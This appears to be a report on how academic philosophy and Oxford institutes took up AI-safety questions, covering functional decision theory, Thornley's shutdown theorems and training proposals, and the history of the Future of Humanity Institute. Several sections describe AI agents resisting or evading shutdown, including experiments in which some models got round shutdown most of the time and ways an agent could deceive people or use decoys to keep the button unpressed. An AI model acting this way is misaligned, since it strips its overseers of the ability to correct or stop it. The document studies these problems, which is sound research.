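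He also doubts that FDT agents do better. An agent who has received the threat does far better by paying. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they get fewer threats, but that depends on the world they live in, which could include someone who punishes people for following FDT. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT.

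If Schwarz were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and also care about other people, perhaps with a vengeful streak to deter blackmailers. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. That is plausible for human beings but less so for a computer program, which other people can copy and run in advance to see what it will do. The philosophers' question about which choice is rational and the forums' question about which agent to build may have different answers.

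Schwarz recommended against publication for other reasons. He says he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, be correctly situated in the literature, and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

His most basic complaint was that the paper was unclear about what the agent is supposed to imagine. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if she took one box, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If she asks about her own act, FDT is a version of CDT, as several of CDT's standard defenders formulate it, combined with a strange claim about English. For example, if you can see that the closed box is empty, you would naturally say that taking only that box would get you nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares seemed committed to saying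 it would get you a million dollars. He advised them to state the theory only in terms of what FDT recommends.

A harder problem is that FDT is a mathematical function, so if it in fact recommends one box, "FDT recommends both boxes" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, at least by the reasoning used in proofs by contradiction, so the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't explain how to work out the probabilities under such a supposition, and flagged this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz knew of no good model for it, and wondered why the agent couldn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. The difficulty is closely related to logical uncertainty, but logical induction doesn't determine what would be the case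 if a false mathematical statement were true.

The authors also claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives a version of CDT from simpler conditions on preferences, but the referee pointed out that FDT appears to violate the theorem's opening assumptions. They claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, but he thought they had fitted their notion of fairness to FDT. They hadn't mentioned two similar theories, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. (The 2017 preprint lists half a dozen predecessors, including a later work by Gauthier.) He found their criticisms of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

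Forum readers responded more to Schwarz's objections to FDT than to his complaints about the paper. One commenter on his post argued that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, FDT agents never receive threats, so the case where they lose out is impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant a very reliable blackmailer who sometimes gets it wrong. The commenter had already argued that the losing cases are then so rare that FDT still wins on average. Schwarz granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better across a population. He thought it fairer to compare how FDT and CDT do over a wide range of problems, however the agent got into them, and he expected CDT to win by that test, though he didn't claim he could prove it was the right one. The two sides largely agree about which agents end up richer, but disagree about whether that is what makes a choice rational. *A Reaction to Wolfgang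 Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a later post on LessWrong, disputes his objections one by one and calls several unfair or wrong.

MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that a leading journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, had accepted a different paper on the same theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein. Its title refers to a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two defenders of CDT, had discussed in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He could flee to Aleppo, but Death is very good at predicting where people will be. If he expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and if he expects to flee, Damascus looks safer, so CDT gives him no stable advice. On the functional view, Death will be waiting in whichever city the man's reasoning selects, so he might as well stay and avoid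 the cost of the trip.

Levinstein and Soares probably helped their paper's chances of publication by beginning with a difficulty that CDT's defenders already recognised. Yudkowsky and Soares had introduced FDT as a new theory and gone on to extortion, voting, the value of information and the foundations of game theory, which gave referees much more to object to. The published paper's conclusions weren't much more modest, as it also claimed that both standard theories face fatal counterexamples. It conceded that a full statement of FDT would need an account of what follows if a mathematical function had a different output, but it was published without one.

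The comparison can't show which difference mattered most. The accepted paper had a trained philosopher as co-author, different referees and perhaps better luck, since Schwarz puts acceptance rates at the top journals below five per cent. He denied that the rejection had anything to do with the authors being outsiders and thought the rejected paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. It seems clear that a philosophy journal would print a defence of FDT that met the usual standards.

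A theory can be published without being accepted by the field, though. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, another forum post, describes a long-running split in which many people in the rationalist community take the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists do not. Its author wrote it because those academics had said so little about the theory in public.

### Thornley's theorems

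Elliott Thornley, who brought the shutdown problem into philosophy, already worked in the field, at the Global Priorities Institute. The institute was a research centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty, separate from the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, takes up the button problem from MIRI's agenda and explicitly requires that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley admits that this is more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but he argues that it belongs to a neglected third branch of decision theory. The first two branches concern how agents do behave and how rational agents would behave. The third, which he calls "constructive decision theory", concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build them. He argues that philosophers can supply the conditions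 on preferences and the proofs, while machine learning engineers help with the training.

Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press it. Interfering would cut the chance to 10 per cent, and trying to bring about a press would raise it to 90. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
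- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it will do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
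- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Better Chances*: if it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Suppose the agent would rather keep running than shut down. By Better Chances, it prefers a 10 per cent chance of shutdown to a 50 per cent chance. The other conditions ensure that it has no other reason not to interfere, so it interferes. If it would rather shut down, it tries to get the button pressed. The six conditions are consistent with one another, but together they imply that an agent with any preference about being shut down will try to control the button.

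An obvious response is to build an agent with no preference about being shut down, but this is hard if the agent also satisfies *Completeness*, which says that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Take an agent whose job is to discover facts and which may have a short or long life. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three. It prefers a long life with four facts to a long life with three, so by transitivity it also prefers the long life with four to the short life with three. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. If each kind of life can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

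One might hope that such an agent wouldn't bother with the button because interfering takes time and resources. Thornley's last theorem rules this out as a general safeguard. A useful agent has to be somewhat patient. If it can find 50 facts today or 101 tomorrow but not both, it should presumably wait. Write each life as a list of daily totals, and assume that the agent doesn't mind whether it shuts down today or spends one more day finding nothing. Then

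$$\langle 0, 101, \text{shutdown} \rangle \succ \langle 50, 0, \text{shutdown} \rangle \sim \langle 50, \text{shutdown} \rangle$$

where ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as". The agent would give up all 50 of today's facts to put off shutdown by a day. A more patient agent would give up more.

To escape these results, designers have to make the agent violate at least one of the conditions, and Thornley goes through the options. The most natural is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but he thinks this can't provide much assurance. An agent that learns not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or get another agent to block it. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether training has produced a general dislike of tampering or only a dislike of specific kinds. The dislike might also be too weak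 to hold when the agent sees an unusually good opportunity. Thornley went on to develop a different option, which is to make the agent violate Completeness.

### Incomplete preferences

If two options are equally good, improving one by a dollar breaks the tie. But someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music may have no preference, and still have none if the law firm adds a dollar to the salary. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. The person's preferences are incomplete, since neither career is better and the two are not exactly equal.

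Thornley's companion piece, *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes building agents that have no preference between any two lives of different lengths. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if both lives are the same length, but has no preference between a short life with five facts and a long life with a thousand. The piece began as an entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest.

The current version goes further. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that such gaps, along with some other conditions, lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. An ordinary agent values an action *a* by multiplying its expected utility at each length by the probability of that length. One can picture the new kind of agent as replacing those probabilities with fixed weights that are the same for every action:

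$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{l} \Pr(l \mid a)\, E[U \mid a, l] \qquad\qquad \text{neutral: } \sum_{l} w_l\, E[U \mid a, l]$$

Suppose an agent will find 5 facts if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, and the two are equally likely. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90 per cent by blocking the button, but the effort means it finds one fact fewer either way. For an ordinary agent, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 facts and blocking it is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5, so it blocks the button. For a neutral agent with equal weights, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and blocking it is worth only 6.5, because the agent counts the lost fact but gives no value to the higher chance of a late shutdown.

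Researchers train such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. This encourages the agents to vary the length at random while doing as well as they can at whichever length they get. Thornley, Roman and colleagues published the method, which grew out of a puzzle about preferences, in a machine learning journal (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2025). Cullen, Garland and colleagues then extended it to other trained agents and to language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

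### Objections to the proposal

Some of the closest criticism came from the forums. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on alignment, argued that agents with incomplete preferences pursue plans that they themselves consider worse than an available alternative. Suppose an agent expects a short life with five facts, and someone offers it a long life with three instead. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. If someone then offers it a short life with four facts, it might accept that too, and end up with one fact fewer than it started with. The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, proves several theorems showing that such agents need not end up worse off in this way.

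A harder objection is that the agent might manipulate the button without favouring longer lives. Suppose a coin toss decides how many facts the agent will find if it stays on, with 10 for heads and 5 for tails. People plan to press the button only if the coin lands heads. The agent could block the button on heads and press it on tails. The overall chance of shutdown would still be one half, but whenever the agent stayed on it would find 10 facts rather than 5. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises this kind of case, in which an agent tampers with the button to get better lives of one length while making no net trade between lives of different lengths. Fixed weights don't obviously prevent this, because the tampering raises the average number of facts found in a long life. In the comments, Thornley agreed with the post that the behaviour people want requires incomplete preferences,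 and was optimistic about overcoming the remaining problems.

He has also had to consider agents that build other agents that lack the same restraint. He argues that a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide what it is doing, so people would probably notice in time to stop it. This is weaker assurance than a proof that the agent leaves the button alone, because it depends on someone watching.

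A neutral agent also takes its possible long lives into account even if it is almost certain to shut down early. One commenter on the forum version of *The Shutdown Problem* thought this proved too much, because if developers could make an AI care about such unlikely scenarios, they could solve the whole safety problem more simply, by training it to do whatever people would have wanted in the unlikely event that humanity had agreed not to build AI before knowing how to make it safe.

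In the most detailed criticism from a philosopher, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether the theorems support the common argument that AI threatens human survival partly because people couldn't turn it off. He points out that in the original set-up nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request can change what an agent prefers, just as a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement may still prefer to drop it when told to. An urgent request from a person is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about what people want will distinguish obeying the request from getting round it. Such an agent violates Thornley's condition that it not care about tampering for its own sake.

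Thornley argued that nobody can be confident of training this attitude into an agent, and that making agents do everything people want is harder still. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thornley wants a reason to be sure that an agent is safe, while Thorstad wants a reason to expect that it will be disastrous. The theorems alone don't establish that an unsafe agent is likely, and the example of the dog doesn't establish that training will make a machine behave decently.

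Thorstad finds the experiments inconclusive as well. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models work through maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent or less in o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Another team found that resistance vanished in the three leading models it tested once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes from this that people should word shutdown requests carefully. No model in the experiment was in a position to cause serious harm, so the results can't show what a model would do if it were.

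His other main objection is that Thornley's solution costs too much. Cullen and colleagues test their agents in small grid games, where the agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. They score each agent on two measures:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l) \log_2 \Pr(l)$$

$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} \Pr(l) \times \frac{\text{expected coins in a game of length } l}{\text{most coins one can expect in a game of length } l}$$

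Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every game length equally likely. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game allows a hundred. An agent that always lengthens the game collects 100 coins and scores 0 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness. An agent that lengthens it half the time averages 50.5 coins but scores 1 on both measures. The neutral agent's shortfall grows with the number of coins in the long game, but the usefulness score does not measure it. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

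This loss comes from the safety property, since an agent that would lengthen its own run for another 99 coins also has a reason to resist being switched off. People can still choose to give the agent more time. The loss is therefore greatest in jobs where the agent has to secure its own extra time, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the property.

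### Journals, money and posts

Philosophy editors have set aside some space for this kind of work. *Synthese* published a collection on decision theory and the future of artificial intelligence, and *Philosophical Studies* ran an issue on AI safety. A paper in either journal counts towards a philosopher's promotion as usual, so philosophy comes closer to passing the publications test than any of the other tests from the start of this report. But a special issue usually appears only once, and it doesn't fund anyone's salary.

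Money came mostly from donors interested in AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship that paid philosophers to spend several months on the subject. The center, the Forethought Foundation and the AI Alignment Awards also supported Thornley's article. His acknowledgements list academic philosophers and two anonymous referees alongside Soares and Wentworth, so the paper had critics from inside and outside academia before it was published. However, short fellowships and prizes can't support a new philosopher's career in the field, though they can bring in an established one for a while.

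Thornley issued his 2025 proposal as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, and by that December a paper he wrote with colleagues listed him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One philosopher's move between two strong universities is a good sign, although the affiliation doesn't show whether the post is permanent. Most of his co-authors on the training experiments were at other universities, and Cullen, the first author of the follow-up, gives an engineering address at Oxford. This fits Thornley's plan for philosophers to work with engineers, but it also makes it unlikely that any single department will regard the whole project as its own.

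### What philosophers took up and what they left

Philosophers took up the parts of both questions that they could treat as puzzles about choice and preference. They already studied incomplete preferences, and Thornley applied them to the shutdown problem. People who build and test AI then drew on this work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes how to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a shutdown test, cites Thornley's journal article and his later proposal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines shutdown with the assistance game, a model in which a machine acts for a person whose goals it has to learn.

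They made less progress on the questions that set FDT apart from older theories. A complete version of FDT would need to explain what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and when two physical systems count as running the same function. Schwarz raised the first question as an objection to the paper. Levinstein and Soares could publish without answering it, but at MIRI it was part of the research programme.

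The shutdown problem also became narrower in the journals. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would tolerate correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair its safety measures if they broke, and continue to do all this as it changed or built new agents. Thornley concentrates on the shutdown button, and Thorstad explicitly sets aside the requirements on deception and repair. Focusing on the button made it possible to prove theorems. But an agent could pass Thornley's test by leaving the button alone and still mislead people about whether they should press it, unless misleading them also counts as tampering. Thornley thinks there is probably no simple formula for what counts as tampering.

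## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

From 2005 to 2024, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff grew to about 40 and included mathematicians, computer scientists and an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. They studied what might destroy humanity or transform it, and AI became one of their main subjects. Hosting such a group is harder than publishing a paper about the shutdown problem, since a philosophy journal doesn't have to employ anyone who works on it.

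Most of what outsiders know about the institute comes from people who worked there. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff and heard some criticism of the institute as well as of Oxford. The university answered his detailed questions with a short general statement. The magazine that published his article has received money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's biggest donor.

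### From a three-year grant to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part paid for Bostrom's institute for three years. For some time the institute had only three salaried researchers, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. A European Union project on the ethics of enhancing human abilities covered some of the institute's costs. Staff delivered what the project required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

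The institute did rather well by ordinary academic standards. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, which any philosophy faculty would easily have recognized as work. Sandberg admits that some of this output was produced to satisfy grants, and that it caused concern about a lack of focus.

The institute's finances changed after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. Until 2016, about 60 per cent of the money came from Martin's school at Oxford, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted research on systemic risk. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest the faculty had ever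 received. The institute also won €2 million from the European Research Council, a public funder, for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty.

Flexible money let Bostrom relax the usual demands on staff. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a longer account of the institute, reports that staff had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. In return they accepted temporary contracts. In the part of the final report on starting a similar institute, Sandberg defends contracts of two or three years. He argues that the university makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, so the institute could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the contract was short. He estimates that perhaps 30 per cent of hires were offered an extension.

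The institute lacked lasting posts partly because Oxford refused to create them, but also because Bostrom and his colleagues preferred high turnover. They were looking for rare people and expected to be wrong about most of their hires. That may be a good way to explore new questions, but it meant that nearly everyone's job depended on the institute's freedom to keep hiring.

From 2018, the institute's Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to find their own research questions. The institute also funded doctoral students at Oxford in subjects from law and computer science to zoology. It gave these students a research community, but they pursued their degrees in other parts of the university.

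### Hiring across disciplines

Suppose an institute inside a philosophy faculty wants to hire a senior mathematician to work on AI. The appointment panel includes philosophers from outside the institute, who can't easily judge the mathematics and will probably rely heavily on where the candidate studied and which universities have employed them. They also have to consider that when the donor's money runs out, the faculty might be left with a colleague who can't teach its courses or supervise its students, and whom the mathematics department never agreed to take.

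A joint appointment doesn't remove the difficulty, because each department has to approve the candidate and will mainly count the publications it recognises. The candidate may end up with duties in both departments but only part of the publication record each one expects. A short junior post is much easier to arrange, since a hiring mistake would last only a couple of years.

Sandberg reports that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". The university also made it very hard to hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He thinks this worked against minorities and in some cases practically stopped the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. He doesn't give details of these cases, so it is hard to know how often credentials were the only obstacle.

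Bostrom complained to Ough that the faculty's idea of hiring was to find somebody to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, to find a replacement. He was caricaturing a sensible practice, since students keep enrolling to study Aristotle and the faculty has promised to teach them. An institute without undergraduates can change its subject every few years, and FHI deliberately did so, moving from human enhancement to AI, pandemics and digital minds.

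The two sides also measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A committee unfamiliar with a topic can still see that a paper on it appeared in a good journal, but it has much more trouble crediting an unpublished idea, even one that turns out to be worth more than the paper.

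Everyday administration made this worse. An administrator at the institute invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a physicist at the institute, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money was for outside software engineers, so Kulveit dropped the expansion.

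By then the institute was an odd fit for the philosophy faculty that hosted it. Ough writes that it had outgrown the faculty, though he doesn't say by what measure. It certainly attracted more public attention than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Every new hire or grant created work for the faculty's administrators, and few of the faculty's philosophers seem to have valued the research.

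### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says the faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiations. A large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. Contracts were short, so the institute began to shrink as soon as it couldn't replace people who left, and by June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017. The governance group, its largest team, had left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

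Senior staff looked for ways to save the rest. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, and handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded. Some staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, which had helped people take their work seriously.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to take back his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reports that Bostrom resigned from Oxford afterwards.

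### What the institute did wrong

Staff at FHI irritated the university in many small ways. They used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute who later helped start a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

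Other colleagues thought Bostrom had neglected a central part of his job. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and made little effort to communicate with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement. Bostrom considered the letter well meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

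Sandberg largely accepts the criticism. He writes that the institute didn't invest enough in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The institute also tried to bypass the faculty by having Open Philanthropy ask the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to staff, this annoyed the university.

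Two scandals followed. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to causes close to the institute's, collapsed amid fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. In the email he used a racial slur and asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people. He now called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but some of his staff disliked the apology. The university suspended and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

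### Which explanations have evidence behind them

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Nobody disputes the statement's dates for the freeze, the decision on contracts and the closure, but the reasons for these events are much less clear. Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close the institute after doing so, and recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field.

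Bostrom says the university privately gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, it said no. Oxford hasn't contradicted his account. Sandberg's account gives the stated reason some support, since he attributes the unspent grant partly to the faculty's limited capacity for processing appointments and partly to the freezes that followed.

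Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and staff suspected that the faculty had sabotaged the move to physics. These are inferences by people who saw the effects of the faculty's decisions but were not present when it made them. The chair declined to comment. The staff might be right, but a small administration overwhelmed by a large and careless institute could have behaved in much the same way.

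Cotton-Barratt's letter, the Bankman-Fried scandal and the controversy over the email all came after the freeze of 2020, so they can't have caused it. They may have made it harder for the institute to recover, or affected the 2023 decision on contracts. At a farewell gathering, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the longest-serving staff, called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough.

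Some of the institute's trouble with Oxford was avoidable, and a director who spent an afternoon a week on relations with the philosophy faculty might have prevented much of it. It would have been harder to persuade philosophers to keep employing dozens of people whose work they had no professional way to assess. It is therefore too simple to conclude that Oxford rejected research on AI risk.

### The alignment work

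FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when hardly any university would have advertised such a job. Dewey later assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy. Armstrong's 2010 technical report, *Utility Indifference*, later became one of the standard attempts to solve the shutdown problem.

His idea was to pay an AI exactly enough compensation that it wouldn't care whether some event happened. Suppose the event is a person pressing a shutdown button. Let *U* measure how well the AI does at its normal task and *V* how well it does at shutting down. If someone presses the button, the AI receives

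$$V + \big(E[U \mid \text{no press}] - E[V \mid \text{press}]\big).$$

Suppose an AI expects 10 units of utility from its task and 2 from shutting down. If it receives another 8 as compensation for shutting down, it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button or causing someone to press it. Armstrong, Soares and two colleagues examined this approach in a 2015 workshop paper on correctable agents. But an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed also has no reason to keep it working, and might take it apart if it needed the wires.

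*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, examined how human interruptions affect machines that learn by trial and error. If people keep stopping a robot when it goes outside, it may learn that going outside brings little reward, or learn to avoid the people. Armstrong and Orseau proved that, under suitable conditions, some standard learning methods eventually learn the behaviour that would have been best without interruptions, while others need a small change to do so. The paper appeared at an established AI conference on reasoning under uncertainty.

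A computer science department would have given Armstrong credit for the conference paper and might have hired someone to write more of them. But his post was in philosophy, where few colleagues would have known how selective the conference was. The earlier report, by contrast, offered a new definition and an argument, had no existing literature to contribute to, and came out in the institute's own series. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists many such reports, on subjects from moral uncertainty to British risk management. They were quick to publish and free to read, but they had little value for a researcher who later needed an ordinary academic job.

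Some of the best-known conceptual work would have suited a philosophy department. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent. He also argued that agents with quite different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Minds and Machines*, a refereed journal on philosophy and AI, published this article and a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on whether people could safely confine an AI to answering questions.

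*Superintelligence* began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk and took five years. A professor with a permanent post could have written a long speculative book in many departments, as philosophers often do. The institute gave Bostrom colleagues from several subjects, who worked in the same building, met regularly to argue about his drafts, and wrote their own papers on topics that came up. A junior academic would have been unwise to spend that time on AI risk in 2009, and few departments would have assembled the group.

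Eric Drexler, the institute's nanotechnology pioneer, probably depended most on its freedom. His book-length technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued against the assumption, common in alignment research and in much of agent foundations, that powerful AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He thought companies could instead develop many services, each for a limited task, and get most of the same benefits with less risk. A philosophy faculty had no obvious reason to employ an engineer to write this, and an engineering department would have expected him to build something.

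Much of the remaining safety research was close to ordinary machine learning, including work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour and having a person supervise a learning system. Jan Leike worked at the institute for a time after a doctorate on idealised agents in a computer science group elsewhere, and later helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. FHI gave researchers like him a place to work on alignment before the large AI companies began hiring for it, but they had learned their technical skills in other departments.

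### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford also hosted a more conventional institute than FHI, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good. Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem there. GPI's stated policy was to prefer projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce, but it presented the results in forms that philosophers and economists recognised. Its researchers published in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Ough noted that GPI had survived the bureaucracy of the same faculty as FHI, and described it as "less zany" and more academically legible than FHI.

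Some of this research was close to agent foundations. Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, rejected in *Philosophical Studies* the argument that an advanced AI must act as if it maximises expected utility because others could exploit it if it didn't. A 2021 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, written with co-authors from outside GPI, considered someone who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right. If there are many agents like her, her choice is evidence about what all of them will do. If she also cares about everyone, the stakes are much higher under evidential decision theory, so she should often follow it even if she thinks it is probably wrong. In an economics working paper, GPI researchers and a co-author studied how to test an AI that might be hiding its aims, using tasks that the AI can't tell are real or not.

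GPI partly solved the problem of hiring senior people from other disciplines. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was a philosopher, but her successor, Eva Vivalt, was an economist at the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt explains that she took leave from Toronto and would return to teach each autumn, or at least the coming one. Because she kept her permanent post at Toronto, Oxford could have a senior economist as director without finding her a permanent post of its own. This arrangement works well, but only for someone who already has tenure.

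GPI also trained economists before their doctorates, and its alumni went on to universities including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. They would finish their training in established departments and could return to GPI's questions later.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and its closing notice gives no reason. Open Philanthropy, a major funder but not the only one, had recommended £2,065,000 for operating costs in early 2023 and a further £2,395,000 later. There is no public evidence that loss of funding or another dispute with the faculty caused the closure. Mainstream publications evidently helped GPI's researchers to pursue academic careers, but did not make their posts at GPI permanent.

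Interdisciplinary centres with much more conventional subjects have the same weakness. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, a hub for the arts and humanities, because it was not financially sustainable in its current form. According to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026), the university wanted its faculties to support interdisciplinary work instead. Universities can usually close such a centre without changing their degree programmes, which makes closure a tempting way to save money.

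### The group in Prague

Kulveit, whose forecasting grant had been too awkward for Oxford, co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, where he had earned his doctorate in physics. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* invited people interested in "conceptual work on agency" who preferred an academic setting in Europe. The founders began with the boundary between any two systems that have different goals, such as a person and an AI, or a company and a government. Each boundary has its own alignment problem, and researchers usually study these problems one at a time. The group wanted to know what happens when the problems affect one another.

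Its academic home is the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose members come from fields such as statistical physics, evolutionary biology and anthropology. The center is a more natural host than a philosophy faculty because nobody there expects a colleague's work to resemble their own. Its *Natural and artificial intelligence* page lists six contributors, with Kulveit as coordinator, though being listed doesn't imply a permanent post.

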